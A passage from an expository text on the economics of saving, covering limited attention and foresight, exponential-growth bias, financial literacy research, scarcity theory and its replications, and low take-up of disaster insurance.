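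Gabaix and Laibson's model also assumes that the agent acts as if it will learn nothing more about the future, so the agent sees no benefit in keeping its options open. The argument that unforeseen needs lead to stockpiling depends on that benefit. Their result shows that blurred foresight can make an agent neglect the future, but not that this happens when the agent realises it will know more later.

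### Delayed payments and difficult arithmetic

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether hyperbolic choices come from people's preferences or from the difficulty of the task. They asked 500 people to choose between payments at dates up to seven years apart, and also to value payments they would receive immediately. For example, an immediate payment might be $50 after it had shrunk by 4 percent twelve times. That payment is worth $30.64 to anyone, however impatient, so any other answer is a mistake.

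People's choices followed nearly the same pattern in both tasks. They valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. When twelve rounds of shrinking replaced each year, the rate fell by 4.8 points. People who gave low values in one task also tended to give low values in the other (a correlation of 0.34).

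In a separate experiment with 645 people, Enke and colleagues measured cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether their choice was the best one for them. After each choice, people stated how sure they were that they had given their true valuation, and they expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their choices. As the delay grew from about a month to seven years, the implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in choices people doubted and by a factor of 2 in choices they felt sure about. A version with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results.

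Enke and colleagues then made the task harder by writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems that people had to solve in 25 seconds. Average doubt rose from 21.7 to 35.2 percent, and choices became more hyperbolic. The added time pressure may have contributed, but the preferences involved were the same, so the difficulty of the decision seems to be a cause.

These results also weaken some evidence for present bias. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the choices without delays, they got a beta of 0.85, which could only have come from errors. But people were slightly more patient, by 3 to 4 percentage points a year, when both payments were delayed equally. This difference was unrelated to cognitive uncertainty, so some present bias probably remains once errors are removed.

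### Default answers and the response to risk

In these experiments, uncertain people looked less patient than others over short delays but more patient over long ones. A prior of zero cannot explain this, because it would make them less patient at every delay. Enke and Graeber suggest that people who struggle with a problem move their answers toward a default. Suppose 100 dollars is really worth 96 to someone if it comes in a month and 3 if it comes in seven years. If they move halfway toward a default of 50, they answer 73 and about 27, so they seem very impatient over the month and very patient over the seven years.

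If saving decisions work the same way, their difficulty should have a clearer effect on how saving responds to risk than on the amount saved. The table shows the results when the patient agent in the two-period example chooses a saving level halfway between the right one and a default.

| Default amount of saving | Saves if next income is certain | Saves if next income is 150 or 50 | Response to risk |
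|---|---|---|---|
| No default, solves the problem correctly | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 15 | 20.6 | 5.6 |

With a default of 30, the agent saves far more than it needs but still responds only half as strongly to risk as it should. Evidence for the weaker response comes from *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025), which reports 30 experiments on decisions including saving, taxes and forecasting. In 93 percent of the experiments, people with more cognitive uncertainty responded less to changes in the facts that should have guided their decision.

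### People who seldom plan

Inattention can also lead people to save more. Reis (2004), in *Inattentive Consumers*, modelled people for whom it takes effort to gather information about their finances, make sense of it and decide what to do. They make a spending plan, follow it for a while without checking their finances, and then make another. Between plans, any unexpected gain or loss changes their bank balance but not their spending. The longer they go between plans, the further the balance may drift from what they expected, so prudent people save more to protect themselves.

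Reis solved the model exactly by assuming that people's dislike of a gamble does not depend on how wealthy they are. The best time between plans is then

(1/r) × ln(1 + √(4K / (Aσ²))),

where r is the interest rate, K is the cost of making a plan, A is absolute risk aversion and σ² is the variance of shocks to wealth. People wait longer if planning is expensive and plan more often if their finances are risky. With one set of estimates for American incomes, someone who earns about $6,900 a quarter would go more than two years between plans even if each plan cost only $30.

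The extra saving is small in this case. By Reis's formulas, someone who paid constant attention would save about $53 a quarter as a precaution, and the person who plans every two years would save $3.40 more, or about 6.5 percent. If making a plan cost $500, that person would plan about every seven years and save about 27 percent more as a precaution than someone who paid constant attention.

Having to put moderate effort into planning can raise saving, but when planning takes far more effort, people stop doing it and save little. Some people in Reis's model fix the amount they save and spend whatever is left. Their spending absorbs every surprise, so they have less need to revise the plan, and if planning takes enough effort they never do. Reis finds that these people save less than those who plan their spending.

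Surveys show a similar split. Reis cites Lusardi's finding that about a third of Americans over 50 had hardly thought about retirement, and that people who had planned had more wealth. Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy surveyed a pension provider's members and found that about a quarter of households had no financial plan, and that these households had saved significantly less. Among those with a plan, people who had kept it longer had more wealth, as the model predicts. Wealth may also give people a reason to plan, and both studies tried to account for this by using signs of how difficult planning was for each person, such as confidence in their mathematical skills. But those skills may help people build wealth in other ways.

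Inattention can also delay the response to risk. In 1992 the US government reduced the tax withheld from employees' pay by about 29 dollars a month, and about half of people surveyed one to two months later had not noticed. Reis suggests that people immediately notice dramatic events, such as losing a job. This might help explain why saving responded more clearly to German reunification and the Chinese layoffs than to ordinary differences in job risk.

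### Losing track of one's own wealth

A household may not know how much it has, particularly if its wealth includes the value of its future pay. Luo, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Rational inattention and the dynamics of consumption and wealth in general equilibrium*, build on work by Sims, who treated attention as a limited capacity to take in information. In their model, people receive a noisy reading of their total wealth in each period, and the reading removes a share θ of their uncertainty. With perfect information θ is 1. With less, the amount they save as a precaution is multiplied by

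θ / (1 − (1 − θ)(1 + r)²).

At an interest rate of 3 percent, precautionary saving rises by about 6 percent if each reading of a person's wealth removes half the uncertainty about it, and more than doubles if each reading removes a tenth. People with poor information respond only partly to real changes in their wealth, which on its own would make their consumption less risky. But they also respond to errors in these readings, and their mistakes carry over from one period to the next, which adds more risk than the partial response removes.

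It is hard to say which of these values is realistic. Luo and colleagues report that surveys of economic forecasts suggest a θ of about one half, but their model needs a θ of about one tenth to match how much consumption and wealth vary among American households. The effect on saving could therefore be minor or very large.

The result also depends on prudence. Sims and others first studied this kind of inattention with quadratic utility, which lacks prudence, so the added risk would not raise saving in those models. People also need enough capacity to keep their errors from growing without limit. At 3 percent interest, this requires a θ above about 0.06.

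Total saving may not rise even when each person wants to save more. In the model by Luo and colleagues, one person can save only if another borrows, so total saving stays at zero. When attention falls from perfect to a θ of one tenth, the interest rate falls from 3.41 to 2.89 percent. In an economy that could invest the extra savings in buildings or machines, some of the desired increase in saving would occur.

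### Agents that know their limits

The people in both of these models know how wrong they may be. Suppose the agent in the two-period example will certainly earn 100 in each period, but its bank balance is equally likely to be 30 higher or 30 lower than it thinks. It learns the true balance only after its first-period spending. If it knows about the possible error, it saves 4.3. If it trusts its figures completely, it saves nothing and may have only 70 to spend in the second period.

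Like an agent that foresees its own overspending, one that expects to make mistakes with its savings later may save more or less now. Suppose the agent with 300 for three periods expects to split what remains after the first period 60 to 40 instead of equally. It saves 201.4 instead of 200 if its relative risk aversion is 2, and 199.3 if it is 0.5. With logarithmic utility, where risk aversion is 1, it still saves 200. As in Salanié and Treich's result, the direction depends on whether risk aversion is above or below 1, and the effect is again small.

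Limited computation therefore leads an AI agent to stockpile only if it recognises that its forecasts or records are unreliable, expects resources to be useful for needs it cannot foresee, and has something to lose from running short. Errors about its resources could then increase saving, while noise about the value of future outcomes could reduce it if the agent's prior gave those outcomes little value.

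One agent can have both limits. Suppose the agent in the two-period example is unsure of its balance by 30 and gives the next period a weight of 0.8 because it cannot foresee that period clearly. It borrows 5.8. If it knew its balance exactly, it would borrow 11.1, so the uncertainty raises its saving by 5.3, although it still has no reserve.

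## Misjudging compound growth and knowing little about finance

Someone who knows their balance and cares about the future can still save the wrong amount if they misjudge how savings grow. Suppose they invest 100 at 7 percent a year. They earn 7 in the first year, but in the second they also earn interest on that 7, and after 40 years they have 1,497. A person who ignores compounding expects to earn 7 every year and end up with only 380. Exponential-growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast compound interest grows a sum.

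Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measure how accurately a person allows for compounding. Someone with an accuracy of a expects one unit invested for T years at an interest rate of i to become

(1 + ai)^T + (1 − a)iT.

An accuracy of 1 gives the correct answer, while an accuracy of 0 gives 1 + iT, which leaves out compounding. Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans to value investments accurately, and let them use calculators or ask for help. The median accuracy was 0.6, and someone with that accuracy would expect 630 in the example. About a third had an accuracy of 0.

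The growth of regular savings is even harder to estimate. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked 99 students how much they would have if they deposited 400 dollars a month for 40 years at 10 percent interest. The correct answer is more than 2 million dollars. Most students with a calculator answered 211,200 dollars, because they added up the deposits and then added 10 percent once. Students who had to guess gave a similar median answer.

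### Why underestimating growth can raise saving

People who underestimate growth think saving is less rewarding than it is, but they also overestimate how much they need to save to reach a fixed goal. Someone who needs 100,000 in 40 years can invest 6,678 now at 7 percent. If they ignore compounding, they will think they need 26,316, almost four times as much. McKenzie and Liersch found the same error when they asked students how much to deposit each month to reach their own retirement goal. At 10 percent interest, at least 96 percent of the students named more than they needed.

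When people have no fixed savings goal, the effect of the bias depends on their preferences and on when their income arrives. In the table, someone has 100 now, can invest it at 7 percent for 40 years, and values spending now and spending in 40 years equally. In the last two columns, they also receive 380 at the end of the 40 years.

| Relative risk aversion | Saves, no later income | Saves if they ignore compounding | Saves, with 380 later | Saves if they ignore compounding |
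|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 92.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 37.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 33.9 | 0.4 | −32.2 |

If people have no later income and their risk aversion is above 1, underestimating compound growth makes them save more, because they worry about having too little later and try to make up for growth that seems slow. All the estimates of risk aversion in earlier sections were above 1.

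A later income reverses this result. An income of 380 in 40 years is worth only 25.4 now, since 25.4 would grow to 380 by then. Someone who ignores compounding thinks it is worth 100, so they feel richer than they are and spend more. With a risk aversion of 2, they want to borrow 32.2. That debt would grow to 482, more than the 380 they expect to repay it with, so a careful lender would refuse.

Most people earn their income over several decades, so they are likely to overestimate what their future pay is worth today. Levy and Tasoff calculated that someone who earned typical American wages from age 20 to 65 would spend too much at 20 if they did not plan to cut their spending as they aged. They assumed a real interest rate of 5 percent, no risk and unrestricted access to credit.

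The bias can also make people change their plans. Savers find that their balance has grown more than they expected and decide to spend more, while borrowers find that they owe more than they expected and have to cut back. A commitment device could therefore do harm by holding people to a plan they made when their estimates were worst.

### Growth bias, present bias and retirement savings

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences. They inferred the bias from how far people underestimated the interest rate on a loan. McKenzie and Liersch object that people could make this mistake for other reasons, such as forgetting that someone who repays in instalments owes less each month.

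Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) later measured growth bias more directly and compared its effect with that of present bias. For *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, they surveyed 2,315 American adults from two nationally representative online panels. They asked about growth and time preferences in separate surveys several weeks apart, so that answers to one survey would not influence answers to the other.

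The researchers measured growth bias with five questions about the value of investments, and paid up to 3 dollars for each answer, depending on how close it was. One question was what 100 would become after 20 periods at 10 percent. The correct answer is 673, and someone who ignores compounding would answer 300. The average accuracy was 0.55. About 32 percent of people ignored compounding almost completely, 39 percent partly allowed for it, 20 percent were accurate and 9 percent overestimated growth.

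To measure present bias, the researchers offered people hypothetical choices between 100 dollars today and a larger sum in a year, and between 120 dollars in one year and a larger sum in two. Each answer determined the next offer, so five questions were enough to find roughly where a person would switch to the later sum. By this measure, 57 percent of people had a beta below 1. The two biases were almost unrelated (correlation −0.04), so they probably have different causes.

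Goda and colleagues then compared people's retirement savings, controlling for income, education, age, family circumstances and attitude to risk. They also controlled for scores on three questions about finance and five reasoning problems, because growth bias might otherwise have reflected general ability. At age 65, people whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower had about $20,000 less in retirement savings, or 11 percent. People whose beta was one standard deviation lower had about $19,000 less, or 10 percent. Saving about $13 more a month from age 25, at a return of 5 percent, would make up the $20,000 difference.

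Goda and colleagues roughly calculate that removing both biases would raise retirement savings by about 12 percent, if both cause people to save less. This figure is uncertain partly because the measure of growth bias is unreliable. When 135 people answered the questions again, the correlation between their first and second results was only 0.21. Random errors like these usually make a link look weaker than it is. In an earlier version of the study, *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings* (2015), the same researchers corrected for such errors and estimated that the increase could be as high as 70 percent. However, when they looked at proportional rather than dollar differences in savings, the link with growth bias was no longer statistically significant in their main sample.

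Growth bias did not predict whether people had any retirement savings, and it predicted the amount only among those with above-median incomes. It also did not predict savings outside retirement accounts, as we would expect if people hold that money for short-term needs, because compounding adds little over short periods. At 7 percent, 100 becomes 114.5 in two years, and someone who ignores compounding expects 114. The bias therefore does not explain small emergency reserves well, except where it leads people into expensive debt. People who ignored compounding were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used a payday loan in the past five years than people who estimated growth accurately. The average rate was 8 percent, and the difference was only marginally significant.

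### What people know about finance

Compound interest is one part of financial literacy, the knowledge people need to manage their money. The most common test has three questions, which Lusardi and Mitchell developed:

- If 100 dollars earns 2 percent a year for five years, will there be more than 102 dollars, exactly 102 or less?
- If savings earn 1 percent while prices rise by 2 percent, will they buy more after a year, the same or less?
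- Is it true that shares in a single company are usually safer than a fund that holds shares in many?

The correct answers are "more", "less" and "no". In Goda and colleagues' sample, 47 percent got all three right. The first question doesn't test whether people understand compounding, since simple interest alone brings the total to 104 dollars after two years.

*A decade of tracking financial literacy in America* (Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a longer, 28-question test given to 3,602 American adults in January 2026. They answered 47 percent of the questions correctly on average, significantly less than a year earlier. The average has never been above 52 percent since the survey began in 2017. When asked how long an unpaid debt would take to double at 20 percent compound interest, only 40 percent chose the correct answer, less than five years.

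People knew least about risk, answering 36 percent of questions on it correctly. In one question, they had to compare a 5 percent chance of winning 200 dollars with a 0.01 percent chance of winning 90,000 dollars. Only 46 percent knew that the first lottery was worth more on average, at 10 dollars against 9. People deciding how large a reserve to hold must similarly weigh common small expenses against rare large ones, so a poor understanding of risk may matter more for precautionary saving than a poor grasp of compound interest.

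People with very low financial literacy scores were four times as likely as those with very high scores to lack enough savings outside their retirement accounts to cover a month's expenses. This comparison is weak evidence of cause, because people with high scores also tend to have higher incomes.

Lusardi and Mitchell argue that financial knowledge leads people to plan for retirement, and that planning helps them build wealth. The new survey is consistent with the first claim. It included six further questions on retirement topics such as Social Security and life expectancy. Among workers who got at least four right, 60 percent had worked out how much they needed to save, compared with 26 percent of those who got none or one. Goda and colleagues likewise found that people who did better on the three standard questions had thought more about retirement, but growth bias made no significant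 difference to planning.

### Does knowledge lead to wealth?

Wealth also gives people a reason to learn about finance. Goda and colleagues cite an estimate that people with below-median financial literacy lose half a percentage point of annual return. Avoiding that loss is worth 500 dollars a year to someone with 100,000 dollars invested, but only 5 dollars to someone with 1,000.

If opportunities to save taught people about compounding, people with higher incomes should be more accurate. Goda and colleagues found no significant link between income and accuracy after controlling for other characteristics. Wealth may explain part of the connection, though probably not all of it. In the 2015 version, they also gave randomly chosen people help designed to counter one of the two biases, then asked how much they would save in a hypothetical retirement plan. More biased people responded more strongly,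 which supports a causal effect, though people may not save what they say they would.

Experiments in financial education test more directly whether knowledge changes behaviour. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) combined 201 studies of saving, debt, investment and similar behaviour. Some tested the effects of education, and others measured what people already knew.

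| Kind of study | Number of studies | Average correlation with financial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Education, randomised trials | 15 | 0.009 |
| Education, other designs | 75 | 0.034 |
| Existing knowledge, with instrumental variables | 24 | 0.070 |
| Existing knowledge, ordinary regression | 87 | 0.153 |

Some studies used instrumental variables, a method that isolates differences in knowledge that have an outside cause, so that wealth or personality cannot explain them. In these studies, the link between financial knowledge and behaviour shrank by more than half. Fernandes and colleagues found in their own surveys that the link also weakened sharply once they controlled for psychological traits that earlier researchers had left out. What people already know about finance is therefore partly a sign of other differences between them.

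Financial education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in behaviour, but even an effect that small could be worthwhile if the course is cheap. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.034. If half the people in a study take a course, and half of everyone in the study saves regularly, that correlation means 51.7 percent of those who took the course save regularly, compared with 48.3 percent of the others. In the randomised trials, however, the corresponding difference was less than 1 percentage point and could have been due to chance. Even long courses had almost no effect after 20 months.

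Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants. On average, financial education improved both knowledge and behaviour, with effects about as large as those of education in other subjects. The result held when they allowed for the possibility that researchers publish successful trials more often. GFLEC, a financial literacy centre, notes in a summary, *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs*, that the trials took place in 33 countries and that budgeting, saving and credit improved most.

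Kaiser and colleagues had five times as many randomised trials, so their conclusion that education usually has some effect is more reliable. It doesn't follow that the effect lasts until retirement. Fernandes and colleagues recommend teaching people just before they make a particular decision, so that they have less time to forget.

It is also unclear what people gain from a finance course. Netemeyer, Lynch and Lichtenstein (2024) compared students who took a semester of personal finance with students who did not. The course greatly increased both students' knowledge and how much they thought they knew, but only the second increase accounted for the changes in their behaviour. Confidence may help people act on what they have learned, but it could also stop them from seeking help.

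### When a calculator is enough

A lack of knowledge differs from a lack of computing power. Raising 1.07 to the power of 40 takes only six multiplications with repeated squaring, so even an agent with very little computation can avoid exponential-growth bias if it knows the method and recognises when to use it.

People often misjudge compound growth even when they have the tools to calculate it. McKenzie and Liersch asked students how much someone who starts saving 20 years late would need to save each month to end up with as much as someone who saves 100 dollars a month for 40 years. At 10 percent interest, the correct answer is 773 dollars, but the median answer was 200. The students could use calculators that handled exponents, and those who correctly explained compound interest did no better than the rest.

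Overconfidence makes people less likely to look for help. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people overestimated their ability to answer questions about compound growth, even with a spreadsheet. Those who know least about finance also seem to be the least likely to ask an AI tool about it. In the 2026 survey, 14 percent of people with very low scores had used one for information about personal finance, compared with 26 percent of those with very high scores.

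Doing the calculation for people may work better. McKenzie and Liersch showed 250 employees of a large American company either their current retirement balance or an estimate of what it would be at 65. Interest in saving more rose among 41 percent of those who saw the estimate and 27 percent of those who saw the current balance. The experiment did not test whether they then saved more, but Goda and colleagues cite two field experiments in which efforts to correct growth bias did raise retirement saving. But people's estimates of compound growth did not improve when Levy and Tasoff showed them a graph of it.

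## How scarcity draws attention to immediate needs

Working out how much to save takes attention, and people who are short of money may have little attention to spare. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir developed this idea into scarcity theory. They argue that having too little money, time or anything else a person needs changes how anyone thinks, whatever their character.

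A person with an unpaid bill concentrates on it and may deal with it well, but neglects less urgent matters, such as what a loan will cost next month. Mullainathan and Shafir call this tunnelling. Worrying about the bill also takes up mental capacity, or "bandwidth", which leaves less for other decisions. In this state people take out expensive loans to solve today's problem, and the repayments leave them shorter of money than before. Tunnelling and the loss of capacity could each occur without the other.

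### Why a shortage might last

Suppose one household earns 50 in each of two periods and another earns 150. Each has an even chance of facing an expense of 30 in the second period. Both have logarithmic utility, and there is no interest or discounting. If neither saves and the expense arrives, the poorer household has 20 left and a marginal utility of 1/20, or 0.05, while the richer one has 120 left and a marginal utility of 1/120, or about 0.008. The poorer household should save 10, a fifth of its income in the first period, and the richer one should save about 8.3.

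If this period's bills take up all the poorer household's attention, it may overlook the possible expense and save nothing. The richer household has no urgent bills, so it still saves 8.3. Scarcity theory therefore predicts that the households that would benefit most from a reserve will save the least.

Without a reserve, a single expense can turn into lasting debt. Suppose the poorer household has 20 left after the expense and borrows another 20 at 50 percent interest to spend 40. Next period it repays 30 out of its income of 50, which leaves it with 20, and it takes out the same loan again. It can keep spending 40 per period indefinitely, paying 10 in interest each time. After three repayments, it has paid as much in interest as the original expense and still owes as much as before. Living on 20 for one period would end the debt, but a household that thinks only about the current period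 will keep putting this off.

### Borrowing in games

In *An exercise in self-replication*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir describe five experiments from 2012 in which they made people "rich" or "poor" in computer games. In one experiment, 68 people played a shooting game. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) re-examines this experiment. Rich players had 150 shots (15 per level), and poor players had 30 (3 per level). Some players in each group could take extra shots on a level, but each extra shot reduced their total budget by two shots.

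Among players who could not borrow, the poor took longer to aim and scored 2.31 points per shot, compared with 1.67 for the rich. Poor players who could borrow took extra shots equal to 24 percent of their budget, compared with 2 percent for the rich, and scored less than poor players who could not borrow. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity had made people concentrate on the current level and neglect the shots they would lose later by borrowing. In a quiz where time was scarce, poor players again borrowed a larger share of their budget, 22 percent compared with 8 percent for the rich.

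In another experiment, people who had few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of attention, as if concentrating had tired them. Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018 and did not find the effect. Shah and colleagues then repeated all five experiments with much larger samples of 876 to 1,439 people. Nine of their 13 results replicated, including the extra borrowing and the longer aiming. But in the word game experiment, poor players did slightly better than rich players on the attention test. Poor players also showed little sign of overlooking useful information about later rounds.

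The extra borrowing is therefore reliable, but tho Pesch and colleagues found a simpler explanation for it in the rules of the game. Targets disappeared once a player hit them, so later shots on a level earned less. The first shot earned 2.81 points on average, the third 1.80 and the fifteenth 0.69. Poor players averaged more points per shot because they had only three shots per level. In the larger replication, rich players did just as well with their first three shots.

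Players could borrow only after they ran out of shots. This happened to poor players on 45 percent of levels and to rich players on 2 percent. When they had the chance, rich players always borrowed, while poor players borrowed 69 percent of the time. But only 40 percent of rich players ever had the chance, and those players may have been unusual.

To make the comparison fairer, tho Pesch and colleagues gave 174 new players equal chances to spend shots on insurance against a later loss of points. Poor players bought about as many of the eight worthwhile policies as rich players did (4.7 against 4.9), and were less likely to buy two policies that cost more than they were worth. If scarcity made people neglect the future, poor players should have bought less insurance.

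In the original game, borrowing was a mistake for everyone, but poor players were tempted to borrow far more often. A shortage can therefore lead to debt without changing how anyone thinks. The same could happen to any agent that can borrow against later periods and sometimes misjudges how much it will lose by doing so, including an AI agent near the end of its budget.

### Shoppers in New Jersey and farmers in India

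*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) studied people's real money worries. The researchers asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to consider financial problems, such as how they would pay for a car repair. The repair cost $150 for some shoppers and $1,500 for others. With the problem still on their minds, the shoppers solved Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles common in intelligence tests, and did a task in which they often had to resist their first impulse.

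Shoppers with below-median incomes did about as well as richer shoppers when the repair was cheap, but much worse when it was expensive. The richer shoppers did equally well in both cases. When the researchers used the same numbers in problems that didn't involve money, the larger numbers no longer affected poorer shoppers more. Mani and colleagues compared the drop in poorer shoppers' performance on the expensive repair problems to the effect of losing a night's sleep, or about 13 IQ points.

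Collins, in *Scarcity*, recounts Wicherts and Scholten's argument that the effect appeared only because the researchers had divided shoppers into rich and poor instead of using each person's income. Mani and colleagues found the effect again when they pooled three of their experiments. It is still less certain than it first seemed, because dividing people into two groups discards most of the information about their incomes.

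Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu before and after the harvest that provides most of their income.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Had pawned belongings in the past 15 days | 78% | 4% |
| Had a loan outstanding | 99% | 13% |
| Raven's puzzles solved, out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Time taken on a test of mental control | 146 seconds | 132 seconds |
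| Errors on that test | 5.93 | 5.16 |

Sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so the researchers could separate the effect of payment from that of the season. Many farmers took the first test after they had harvested but before the money arrived. These farmers showed a similar difference before and after payment, so hard work and uncertainty about the crop probably do not explain it. To check for practice effects, the researchers tested another 100 farmers only after the harvest. They did about as well on the puzzles as farmers taking them for the second time, though practice may explain some of the fall in errors on the other test.

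The farmers could foresee the lean months, which came every year, yet nearly all were in debt by then. Mani and colleagues note that such farmers find it hard to spread their spending evenly between harvests. The study shows how the farmers' thinking changes when money is short, but it does not explain why they had not saved more from the previous harvest.

### How much mental capacity scarcity takes up

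Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects on thinking. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* (Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi, 2025) cites a review of 13 studies that tested whether reminders of scarcity harm poorer people's thinking more than richer people's. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, or about one IQ point, and the margin of error included zero. Results varied widely between studies.

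Szecsi and colleagues then ran an experiment with 4,280 people in Hungary. Some saw phrases such as "unpaid bills", while others saw neutral ones such as "cold water tap". All participants wrote down what came to mind, then did a task designed to detect brief lapses of attention. The financial phrases did not harm poorer people's attention more than richer people's. But the phrases made people think about scarcity without making them worry about their own finances, so a real unpaid bill might still have an effect.

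*Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026) reports an experiment in two regions of rural China, Yunnan and Shaanxi. The researchers prompted some people to think about urgent financial needs and gave others an easier problem. In Yunnan, those thinking about urgent needs solved 54.6 percent of Raven's puzzles, compared with 61.5 percent for the others. In Shaanxi, the two groups did not differ meaningfully. Income did not change the effect in either region, although scarcity theory implies that the drop should be larger for poorer people.

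O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 scarcity studies online, with 2.5 times as many people as the originals. Only four gave significant results. In three of these, researchers made people feel short of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. In one of the four, listed in FORRT's replication atlas entry *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making*, perceived scarcity affected how much people borrowed. Scarcity had little effect on cognitive ability.

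After some of the original researchers complained, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues withdrew one unsuccessful replication because its materials differed from the original's (*Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, 2022). They also corrected small errors in two others, but the results barely changed.

Reminding people of money problems may have less effect than running out of money. But Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) found no difference in thinking or decisions between low-income Americans tested in the week before payday and those tested in the week after. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, suggest that payday may have relieved less financial strain than the changes in other studies did, or that these Americans were less poor than the people in those studies.

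Kaur and colleagues studied 408 low-income men in rural India who made disposable plates from leaves for two weeks and earned a fixed amount per plate. Some received all their pay on the last day. Others received their earnings to date four days before the last day, with no change in their total pay. Their output rose by 7 percent, with the gains concentrated among the poorer workers.

The plates also had fewer signs of careless work, such as holes from misplaced stitches, though this result was clearer among poorer workers than in the whole group. When the pay per plate rose, the men produced more but made no fewer mistakes, so greater effort probably doesn't explain the improvement. Telling workers when they would be paid had no effect before the cash arrived.

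The timing of payments made much less difference to exam results. *Cash and Cognition* (Eizmendi and Reyes, 2025) studied 185,000 students whose families received cash transfers on randomly varying dates. Students whose families were paid in the days before a college admission exam scored 0.01 standard deviations higher than those whose families were paid the following week. The gain was largest on the final questions and the easier ones, which suggests that the money helped students keep concentrating. College enrolment rose by 0.6 percentage points among those with larger transfers, so even a small effect can matter in an important exam.

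People who are short of money pay more attention to it. On a typical day, about half of a group of Indian plate makers worried about their finances at work. In an eye-tracking study cited by tho Pesch and colleagues, people with a small budget for a restaurant meal spent more of their time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount. However, they were no less likely to ask for the discount, so they had not missed anything useful.

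It is much less certain that this attention to money greatly reduces people's general mental ability. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* cites evidence from Brazilian farmers that income losses predict poorer attention and impulse control. But in *The Psychology of Poverty*, Haushofer and Salicath (2023) reviewed research on how scarcity and stress affect economic preferences and decisions, and judged the evidence "relatively weak".

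### When borrowing is the right choice

*Scarcity mindset’s positive association with using alternative financial services* links a feeling of not having enough to using financial services outside ordinary banking, which typically include payday loans and pawnshops. Tunnelling could explain this link, but people might also use these services because they need money urgently and have no cheaper way to get it.

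The poorer household in the earlier example shows that expensive borrowing can be sensible. After the expense, it has 20 now and will have 50 next period, and it can borrow at 50 percent interest. If it is perfectly patient and fully understands the cost, it should borrow 6.7, which lets it spend 26.7 now and 40 after repaying the loan. If it also needs at least 25 per period to survive, and gets logarithmic utility only from what it spends above that, it should borrow 10.8. Borrowing 20 would be too much in either case.

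Before an emergency, however, a household close to subsistence has more reason to save. With an even chance of the 30 expense next period, the household that needs 25 to survive should save 12.5 now, compared with 10 if it had no such minimum. Otherwise the expense would leave it with less than it needs. A household that earns barely more than its minimum cannot save that much. Urgent need can therefore explain why people borrow in a crisis and why the very poorest have no reserve, but not why households with some money to spare fail to build one.

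People's behaviour when they receive money gives some support to the view that urgent need is the main reason for expensive borrowing. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, workers who were paid early made most of their extra loan repayments on the day the money arrived, which is hard to explain if they were ignoring the cost of debt. The households in Mali that Dean and Sautmann studied became more patient when they had more income or savings. If urgent need is the main reason, explaining the cost of a loan will do little to prevent expensive borrowing, while cheaper credit or a small reserve could do much more.

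## Why people underinsure against rare disasters

A small reserve can pay for a car repair, but few households could save enough to replace a house. Suppose the patient agent in the two-period example earns 100 in each period but has a 1 percent chance of losing 90 in the second. It saves 3.3, which leaves it only 13.3 to live on if the disaster happens. If it could buy insurance for 0.9, the average loss, it could spend 99.55 in each period whatever happened. People with a precautionary motive should therefore want to insure against rare disasters, but many don't buy insurance even when the government pays part of the cost.

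### How many people have cover

The United States set up a subsidised flood insurance programme in 1968. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) reports that fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought a policy voluntarily in the programme's first four years. Rapid City, South Dakota, had 29 policies in June 1972, when a flood caused $163 million in damage. Earthquake insurance also sold poorly. Eight months after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, an insurer advertised earthquake cover in California's newspapers and on television, and sold 61 policies the following month. Sales then fell to about 17 a month.

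Disaster insurance is still rare. About 4 percent of American homeowners have flood insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). In California, 15 percent of homeowners policies included earthquake cover in 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*. Worldwide, natural catastrophes caused $220 billion in losses in 2025, and insurance covered 49 percent of them, the highest share on record, according to the Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026). In emerging economies, 80 to 90 percent of such losses are typically uninsured.

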